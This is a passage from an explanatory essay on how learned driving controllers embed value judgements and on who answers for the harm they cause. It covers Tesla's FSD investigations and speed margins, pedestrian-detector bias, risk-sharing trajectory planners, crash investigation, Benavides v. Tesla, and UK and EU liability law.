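Tesla moved city driving to a learned network early in 2024 and motorway driving at the end of that September, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) covers about 2.88 million cars and 58 reported incidents, with 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car had entered a junction against a red light. Other drivers reported that their cars had turned into oncoming lanes or gone straight from turn-only lanes. Several of the red-light incidents were at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

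By December 2025 the regulator had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and it sent Tesla a long list of questions (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the software had detected, what it planned to do and what information it gave the driver. In 2022 Tesla could answer the main question by listing seven conditions, but here the regulator has to reconstruct the car's behaviour one incident at a time.

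No recall appears to have followed so far, and NHTSA has not published a cause. The investigation covers every version of FSD, including the older programmed ones. There is also little reason to blame imitation for the running of red lights, since people rarely do it on purpose. A network that misread the signal, or mistook the next lane's green light for its own, would also run a red light.

The regulator is also considering a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (October 2026) records an allegation that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence so far is one complaint and three social media videos, and nobody was hurt.

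### Ten per cent over the limit

European governments have recently been arguing about a value judgement in Tesla's FSD software, which they could do because it was expressed as a number. Drivers in Europe could let FSD exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to cut this margin to 10 per cent.

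Suppose a child steps into the road just far enough ahead for a car at 50 km/h to stop in time, given a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s². With the same reaction time and braking, a car at 55 km/h will hit the child at 28 km/h, and a car at 75 km/h will hit the child at 66 km/h.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), adds that the margin will return to zero whenever the driver starts the car. Germany had said it would support approval across the EU if Tesla lowered the limit to 10 per cent and changed the system's name, which is now Tesla Assisted Driving. Ten member states have already approved the system. *Q&A* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, says that all member states may vote on it on 15 December.

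A second function is harder to negotiate over. Tesla asked for permission to let the car exceed the speed limit when this suits the surrounding traffic, whatever margin the driver has chosen. To support the request, it examined 708 moments when its test cars in Europe were speeding near other vehicles. After it excluded slow traffic, 680 remained, and in 98 per cent of these the car was going no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it.

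This is good evidence that the car keeps pace with other drivers, but it doesn't show that keeping pace is safe. If everyone drives past a school at 45 km/h where the limit is 30, a car that does the same passes Tesla's test. There is an argument for keeping pace on a motorway, where a car much slower than the rest can cause a collision. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) asks governments to reject both functions. Its main objection, given in the title, is that the law has already settled how fast a car may go.

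Tesla says its network is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". That claim is hard to reconcile with the change in November. Tesla still uses a network, but it put a limit of 10 per cent on one part of the network's behaviour when governments demanded it.

### People whom the software is more likely to miss

Some value judgements are much less visible than a speed margin. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested object detectors on pictures of American streets and found them about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for time of day and for partly hidden pedestrians.

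Xinyue Li and colleagues later ran a larger test of eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 pictures. The first version of their paper, from 2023, reported detection gaps of about 20 percentage points between adults and children and 7.5 points between people with light and dark skin. The published version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, emphasizes age, reporting that the detectors missed children about 20 points more often than adults. It also reports that the detectors did worse for women than for men at night.

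The evidence for a detection gap by age is therefore stronger than for one by skin tone. Both teams tested research models on single pictures. A robotaxi records a pedestrian in many successive frames and usually also uses lidar or radar, which do not depend on skin colour in the way a camera does. No robotaxi company has published its own detection rates by age or skin tone, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap remains in its cars.

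Production cars can also protect some people less than others. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported night-time tests of automatic emergency braking on three ordinary cars. Two of them hit a dummy pedestrian in more than four-fifths of the runs. Both did worse when the dummy wore reflective strips like those that road workers and others most exposed to traffic wear so that drivers will see them.

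Children are partly harder to detect because they are small. A child 1.1 m tall at 31 m fills as much of the picture, from top to bottom, as an adult 1.75 m tall at 50 m. Training can widen the gap. Suppose 3 per cent of the pedestrians in the training pictures are children, and the engineers can choose between two versions of a detector:

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Total missed per 10,000 pedestrians |
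|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2.0% (194 of 9,700) | 10% (30 of 300) | 224 |
| Version B | 1.9% (184 of 9,700) | 13% (39 of 300) | 223 |

Ordinary training counts every miss equally, so it favours version B, which misses one fewer person overall but nine more children. If the engineers count each missed child twice, version A does better, with 254 weighted misses to version B's 262. Engineers who left the weight at one never decided that children matter less, and probably didn't know there was a decision to make. A company that knew about the gap could also address it outside the network, for instance by slowing the car near schools.

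### The Moral Machine

Public debate has paid far more attention to the question of whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting somebody. The Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018, showed visitors a car with failed brakes and had them choose between two groups of victims. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

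Critics object to the method as well as to the idea of settling ethics by a vote. The visitors chose to take part, and many were young men. They also had to pick one group or the other. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people answer that the car should treat both groups equally, most did, which suggests that the website had partly created the preferences it measured. The scenarios also include information that real cars lack, such as that a pedestrian is a doctor or that a swerve will certainly kill exactly two people.

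In 2017, Germany's ethics commission said that when an accident is unavoidable, any distinction between people by personal features, such as age, sex or physical condition, is strictly forbidden. It said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that people who create the risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it. It also said that engineers cannot standardise or program genuine dilemmas between one life and another in advance. Germany wrote the ban on weighing personal features into its 2021 law on driverless vehicles.

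A written rule is easy to check against this ban, because it must not contain the word "age". A learned controller can treat people differently by age without containing that word. The detector that misses 13 per cent of children does not weigh one life against another, so it probably does not break the German rule, but the effect on a child in the road may be much the same as if it did.

### Sharing out everyday risk

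Trolley cases, in which a car must choose between two certain victims, are extremely rare, whereas a car decides how much room to leave a cyclist many times an hour. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) therefore treat ethics as a matter of who bears how much risk. They follow an expert group of the European Commission, which called such dilemmas a limiting case of managing risk. Defenders of trolley cases can answer that these dilemmas are connected to everyday decisions about risk, because leaving every cyclist a few centimetres less room will, over millions of journeys, also kill somebody, though nobody can say who.

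Their program generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car at 15 m/s hits a 90 kg cyclist and bicycle moving the same way at 5 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6. The harm model leaves out age and sex. Each path then gets a cost:

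J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- J_B is the average risk to everyone in the scene.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two people.
- J_M is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- J_R makes the risk to people count for less if they are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

The weights w set how much each principle counts. The program first rules out any path above a maximum acceptable risk. For the remaining paths, it adds penalties for delay and discomfort, and picks the path with the lowest total. If every path exceeds the maximum, it considers risk alone.

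Take a car overtaking a cyclist while a van approaches. The table uses only J_B and J_E, with equal weights and invented units of risk:

| Path | Risk to car, cyclist, van | J_B | J_E | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1, 6, 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 6 |
| Further out | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Further out and faster | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The program chooses the second path, which halves the cyclist's risk for a slight increase in the total. If the weight for equality were less than a tenth of the weight for average risk, the program would pass close to the cyclist. But if something blocks the second path, a program with equal weights chooses the third over the first, which lowers the cyclist's risk from 6 to 5 but raises the total from 8 to 15. Philosophers similarly object that equality as a goal can count making some people worse off as an improvement.

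Geisslinger and colleagues tested three programs in 2,000 simulated scenes: the one with equal weights, a "selfish" version that considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group. The equal-weight version put its own passengers at about the same risk as the selfish one did, and put others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. The results were less clear for the collisions that occurred in the simulations. Other road users as a whole suffered less harm than under the selfish version, but pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much. The researchers attribute this to the small number of accidents and to errors in their risk estimates.

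The responsibility term is the most disputable of the four, and they did not test it because the simulated traffic could not react to the car. The term could have made the risk to Elaine Herzberg count for less, since she was crossing away from a crosswalk. They acknowledge that a program cannot easily tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for her life.

The term as printed in the 2022 preprint also has a flaw. J_B is an average over all road users, but J_R is a plain sum. In a scene with ten people, one extra unit of risk to a pedestrian who is half responsible adds 0.1 to J_B and 0.5 to J_R, so the cost falls by 0.4 times the weight. Unless the other terms outweigh this, endangering her lowers the total cost, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Readers can find this mistake by hand because the formula is written down. It is probably a slip in the notation, and dividing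 J_R by ten would correct it.

The formula leaves the choice of weights open. Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights to come from a social consensus, and think that countries or even individuals might choose different ones. Letting individuals choose is risky, because buyers tend to prefer cars that protect their passengers whatever the harm to others. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising the risk to its own car, to another road user, and to everyone together. This makes it easier to compare the results, but someone still has to choose whose risk the car minimises.

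### Can anyone add ethical rules to a network?

Geisslinger's planner is only partly programmed. A neural network predicts where other people will move, and the formula uses the predicted probabilities to distribute risk. If the network underestimates how often children run into the road, the formula will apply its fairness rules correctly, but to inaccurate risk estimates.

The same combination could also work the other way round, with a learned controller proposing several paths and a written formula choosing among them. Gros and colleagues recommend hybrids of this general kind, with an explicit ethical goal that the public helps to define and revise. They warn that a purely learned system may put efficiency before safety even if nobody asked for that. But a formula can only choose among the paths it receives, so if every proposed path passes close to the cyclist, the chosen one will too.

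Developers can instead try to train a rule into the network, as Tesla did with stop signs. Tesla later tested its learned software on fixed routes in six European cities. The software passed 92.9 per cent of 2,707 tests at stop signs, one of the lowest rates for any kind of road feature, and a safety driver intervened in the other 191. Tesla does not say how many of these interventions involved rolling stops, and it counts none of them as critical to safety. By contrast, switching off the programmed feature removed it completely.

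Before engineers can impose a rule, somebody has to decide what it should be. The 2018 seminar heard about a draft standard for doing this, P7000, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers finally published as IEEE 7000 in 2021. It sets out a process:

1. The team describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect, including people who never chose to use it.
2. It asks them, or their representatives, what benefits and harms they expect, what the system might do to people's character, and what duties it might breach. These questions come from three traditions in ethics.
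3. It ranks the resulting values, with the agreement of senior management, and records them.
4. It turns them into requirements that engineers can test, and designs the system to meet them.
5. It keeps a record that outsiders can follow from each value to the design.

For the T-junction, the team would have to talk to passengers, drivers on the main road and people who cross the side road on foot. It might then require that the car make another driver brake harder than 2 m/s² no more than once in 1,000 turns. This requirement works equally well for a programmed car and a learned one, because it limits what the car does to other people and does not depend on how the car decides. The standard does not settle whether once in 1,000 is the right figure. The company still ranks the values, and its managers may rank the passengers' time above everybody else's comfort, but they would have to put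 that ranking in writing.

Defenders of learned control can fairly reply that written rules also hide judgements. Tesla's rolling-stop rule referred to "relevant" pedestrians and "sufficient" visibility, and most of the ethical judgement lay in deciding what those two words meant. The function was on the road for 15 months before the company disabled it. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was a plain number in a program, but people outside Uber could not read the program and learned of the delay only after a woman had died.

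Written rules also fail in cases that engineers did not foresee. A car programmed never to cross a solid line will stay stuck behind a broken-down lorry, while a car controlled by a network trained on human driving will probably go round it. For each exception they add, engineers must decide how much risk to accept from oncoming traffic. The network's behaviour also reflects a judgement about that risk, copied from drivers who were never consulted about it.

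Regulators could therefore ask every company for the same few measurements, however it builds its controller. These might include how often its cars make others brake hard, how much room they leave cyclists, how far they exceed speed limits, and how much later they detect a child than an adult. The Dutch authority and the German government got Tesla's speed margin changed using only one such number.

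## Who is responsible when a learned controller causes harm?

A regulator can measure how much room a car leaves cyclists without knowing how its controller works. After a death, people also want to know why it happened and who is responsible, so investigators have to explain that particular event.

### From the log to the cause

Suppose the train with the programmed braking rule overruns on wet leaves, as in the earlier example. Investigators can see from the log and the formula that it slowed at 0.3 m/s² instead of the assumed 0.7. They can then look up who chose 0.7, what tests supported it and who approved it.

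If the train had the learned controller, the log might show that the network commanded only 0.4 of full braking with 1,200 m left on wet rails. The investigators first replay the recorded inputs through the same version of the network. If it commands 0.4 again, they can largely rule out a faulty computer or a corrupted message. The network worked as trained, but they still have to explain why it commanded so little braking.

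Next they change the inputs one at a time. If the command rises to 0.9 when they change the rails from wet to dry, they know that the wet rails made the network brake more gently. They may find a reason in the training records. Perhaps the drivers in the examples braked gently on wet rails but started much earlier, and the network learned to brake gently without learning to start early. The investigators can test this by adding examples of late braking on wet rails and training the network again. If the new version brakes properly, they have found a change that would have prevented the overrun, but they may also find that nobody decided to leave those examples out.

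Altering inputs is harder with camera images. An investigator might erase a bicycle from a recording to see whether the software then recognises the pedestrian, but the edit can leave smudged pixels that cause new errors. Running the network on many similar scenes is often more informative. If a detector reacts late to 60 of 400 people pushing bicycles and to 8 of 400 people without one, the investigators have found a weakness, even if they can't yet explain it. Doctors can likewise link a drug to an illness before they know how the drug causes it.

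Other methods highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output. A common one calculates how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly, but the result can mislead. The two-unit brake controller described earlier commands full braking at 999 m, 1,000 m and 1,001 m, so at 1,000 m this method gives distance an influence of zero, even though distance is the controller's only input and the command at 1,400 m is 0.5. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular highlighting methods produced much the same picture even after the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Such a picture may outline objects without showing what the network learned.

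### What recorders keep, and who can read them

Investigators can replay a crash only if somebody kept the inputs and the exact software version. The UN rules of June 2026 require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system. According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must also report events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain, and the detailed logs are meant to help establish responsibility.

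For example, UN Regulation No. 157, the earlier rule for automated lane keeping, requires a log of when the system started and stopped driving, when it asked the driver to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and which software version it was running. Police can use this to find out whether the person or the system was driving. The regulation does not require pictures, and without them nobody can see what the car detected or replay its decision.

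Eight cameras that each take 20 two-megapixel colour pictures a second produce nearly 1 GB of raw data per second. A recorder could keep the last 30 seconds in 29 GB. Compressing the video saves space but slightly changes the pixels, so the controller may make a borderline decision differently when the recording is replayed. Even a perfect recording of the crash doesn't show what the developers knew beforehand.

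The data also have to reach the people who need them. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on a country road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

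Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent Tesla a record of the crash within moments and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. In October 2024, a hacker working for the lawyers recovered the car's copy and found confirmation that Tesla had received the record. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it.

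The table combines this record with facts from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). The table assumes a steady speed of 62 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1,000 feet | McGee could have seen the junction if he had looked up |
| 5.8 | 525 feet | Limit of the range that the collision warning was designed to monitor |
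| 1.9 | 170 feet | The car detects a vehicle |
| 1.65 | 150 feet | Autopilot aborts with a visual alert and gives no cause |
| 1.3 | 116 feet | The car detects a pedestrian |

The car gave no warning of the obstacles and never used its emergency brakes. It was about 52 m away when it detected the vehicle and would have needed 48 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so only instant full braking could then have prevented the collision.

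Both sides relied on the recovered data at the trial. Tesla's lawyer said it showed that McGee had plenty of time to react, and the victims' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him the road was ending. Both were right about the facts, but the jury still had to decide what the driver and the company should each have done.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. The argument runs roughly as follows:

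1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it learns from experience, so its makers and operators cannot fully foresee it.
3. They cannot fully control it either, because none of them wrote the rule it follows.
4. They therefore do not deserve blame for harm that results from what it learned.

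The machine cannot deserve blame either, so nobody does. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. If the car at the seminar's T-junction pulled out too boldly, its designer, programmer, tester and salesperson could each truthfully say they had never chosen that behaviour.

The argument is strongest for controllers that keep learning in service, because their makers never see the finished controller. A company that freezes its model can test it on millions of scenes before release and find out much of what it will do.

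People can also deserve blame without foreseeing exactly what will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him severely. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns were a foreseeable kind of harm, even though the explosion was unforeseeable. Similarly, Waymo cannot foresee any particular crash, but it can expect its cars to be in two or three injury crashes next week, whoever causes them.

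A company that foresees a kind of harm has a duty to take reasonable precautions against it, and whether it deserves blame depends on whether it took them. If the kind of harm is defined broadly enough, every carmaker can foresee that its cars will kill people, but we do not blame carmakers for every death.

Makers also choose which roads the vehicles use, how fast they may go, what weather they may drive in and when to withdraw them. A company that releases a machine it cannot fully predict has chosen to take that risk, much like someone who decides to keep a tiger. But if the company has tested its cars carefully and they injure far fewer people than human drivers do, releasing them was probably the right decision. It would be strange to blame the company for that decision, even though the cars will still hurt somebody eventually.

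Vehicles without learned controllers can also cause harm for which nobody is to blame, as when a tyre bursts because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. Learning probably makes such cases more common, and it makes them harder to tell apart from cases where somebody was careless.

Society can also decide in advance who will answer for harm. Employers, for instance, generally have to pay for damage their employees do at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. A company can take on the duty to compensate victims, explain what happened and repair the fault without becoming guilty. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody after a machine causes harm but nobody deserves punishment. They may then punish whoever is available.

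Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four separate gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | A carefully tested car pulls out too boldly |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain the harm to those affected | An engineer cannot tell an injured cyclist why the car missed her |
| Public accountability | An institution that can explain it to the public | A regulator cannot tell residents why cars keep entering closed lanes |
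| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent the harm | The data team relies on the testers to notice that wheelchair users are missing, and the testers rely on the data team |

Compensation alone does not close any of these gaps. Crash recordings and experiments on the network can help with the two accountability gaps. The last gap is the easiest to close, because a manager can assign someone the task before anyone is hurt.

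### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the one closest to the accident, who may have had little control over it. One of Elish's examples is the crew of Air France flight 447, who suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

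In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor who reviewed Uber's crash in Tempe, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame. Her main task was to watch the road, and investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television programme. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help, and Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its engineers had also programmed the one-second delay before emergency braking. Elish's term fits Vasquez even though she was at fault, because she was the only person convicted.

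Matthias's argument fits the case much less well. The people who chose the delay and the number of operators could foresee the danger and could have chosen differently. A prosecutor would have struggled to prove a crime by a company in which many people had each made part of the decision, but prosecutors faced this difficulty long before machine learning.

*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Wayve and Uber began carrying paying robotaxi passengers in London on 3 September, in cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while Wayve's software is driving. There is a good reason to have a driver, who can prevent some accidents. But if the software suddenly swerves and the driver reacts a second too late, the law holds the driver responsible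 first, even though the driver had the least influence over how the network learned to steer.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame for the crash in Key Largo. The company had good evidence that he was at fault. He told the police that he had looked down for his phone, and he later accepted that watching the road was his job. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road.

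The victims' side relied on what Tesla had known and decided. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla stated in the owner's manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers use it on country roads too. In three months McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often parked, shifted back into drive and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use.

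Tesla's salespeople may also share responsibility. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, but he believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car.

*Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, on the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog, explains that the judge let the jury consider whether allowing Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle was a design defect. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Insurance Journal reports $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

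Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business federation, supports Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three features that were not standard in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Florida law requires courts to judge a product by what people knew when it was made. The Chamber also warns that braking for objects outside the lane can cause needless stops and rear-end collisions.

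The warning about needless braking is reasonable, but the objection about hindsight is less convincing for the other two features. Tesla's manual already excluded that kind of road, and the company's records showed how McGee was driving. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee on 13 March, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

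The victims' lawyers could point to decisions that people had made about where Autopilot worked and how it supervised drivers, so the jury did not need to know why the network had detected the SUV so late. Lawyers in other cases can use the same approach, but it will not help much if a company made all those decisions well and the only fault lies in what the network learned.

### Who answers under the British Act

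The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to drive safely and legally. While the system is driving, a person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives.

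If the car runs a red light, the government can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate the people affected or pay a penalty. Officials ask whether a person controlling the car would have committed an offence, assuming that nobody can prove anything about that person's state of mind, so they don't have to look for an intention in the network.

The immunity normally ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or users who tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. A user who has just taken control is still protected from the consequences of what the car did earlier, as long as they drive as well as a careful and competent driver would in the circumstances.

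The UK Parliament also made it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold information they have to provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the information would have revealed a greater risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A person the company nominated as responsible for the information can also be guilty, unless they took all reasonable precautions. These offences avoid much of Matthias's problem because they don't require anyone to have foreseen what the network would do. They depend on whether people are honest about what they know, which people can control.

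Hardly any of these protections apply yet. The government cannot authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and it consulted on a draft until 9 September 2026. The draft covers explainability, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Act is expected to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Companies have been able to apply for permits for driverless passenger services since May 2026, but Popa reports that by September none had completed even the first stage in London.

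The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) says the safety framework also provides for independent investigations. Aviation has long separated investigations from blame, partly because witnesses speak more freely if their evidence will not be used mainly to punish them. Robotaxi engineers would have the same reason to be frank about a network's weaknesses.

The Act separates cars that drive themselves from cars that only assist a driver, who remains responsible. Advertising can make the two hard to tell apart, so from 7 January 2027 new regulations will restrict the terms companies may use to sell driver assistance (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026).

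### Compensation under the EU directive

To get compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that remains under its control. If a car learns a dangerous habit six months after sale, the manufacturer may therefore have to pay for the harm.

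The directive also makes a defect in a learned controller easier to prove. If a victim has a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, as it might with a controller that has thousands of learned weights, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove the defect or the link.

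Unless a country has removed the defence, manufacturers can still avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A company might make this argument about a fault that appears once in 100 million miles, and the victim could answer that a simulator would have found it. Courts will have to decide how thorough a search for defects was possible with the knowledge available, rather than how thoroughly the company searched.

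### The engineer who has to sign

Engineers have duties of their own, whoever pays for the damage. Britain's Engineering Council, which sets the standards for professional registration, lists four areas of ethical principle: honesty and integrity; respect for life, law, the environment and public good; accuracy and rigour; and leadership and communication. Candidates for registration must give examples of acting on such principles. Rail Engineer mentions stopping unsafe work and telling senior managers things they don't want to hear.

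David Short told the Royal Academy of Engineering that he doubts whether everyone who uses self-learning tools understands how they reach decisions, and that users need to know the safety limitations. The engineers have to make sure that the railway and its drivers know, before the first rainy day, that nobody tested the braking network on wet rails. Recording this in an internal report is not enough.

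Engineers also need to be judged by a fair standard of what they should have foreseen. George Bearfield, then director of system safety and health at the British rail safety body RSSB, warned the 2018 seminar about hindsight bias, the tendency to see past accidents as more predictable than they were. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged beforehand, 24 per cent thought it should. Of those told a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent in not paying for it.

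Suppose a safety team lists 2,000 unusual hazards and gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident in the next year. If the estimates are right, about two will do so. Afterwards, the entries for those hazards will look like warnings that the team ignored, although they were no more alarming than the rest.

A dated record makes it possible to judge the team fairly, because it shows what the team knew, how likely it thought each danger was and why it accepted the risk. The record can also count against the team. The Boeing engineer asked about a single sensor three years before the first crash, so the question cannot be dismissed as hindsight bias.

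An engineer should not refuse to approve a controller just because nobody can explain its weights, since that would rule out every large neural network, including ones that would save lives. The engineer could honestly approve the braking network for dry rails below 45 m/s if its measured error rate there were acceptable. They should refuse to approve it for wet rails, or for any use where managers want to hide a serious known limit from the people at risk.

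On the evening of 27 January 1986, Allan McDonald, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, refused to sign the recommendation to launch *Challenger*. The forecast temperature was close to freezing, and no shuttle had launched below 53°F (12°C), so the engineers had little evidence that the boosters' rubber seals would work in such cold. One of the company's managers signed instead. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

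McDonald was right to refuse, but his refusal did not stop the launch because somebody else could sign. Companies that build learned controllers should therefore send any refusal to someone who can stop the release and, if that person overrules it, record why. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers also requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if managers overrule their judgement and put life in danger. For a vehicle, that authority may be the regulator.
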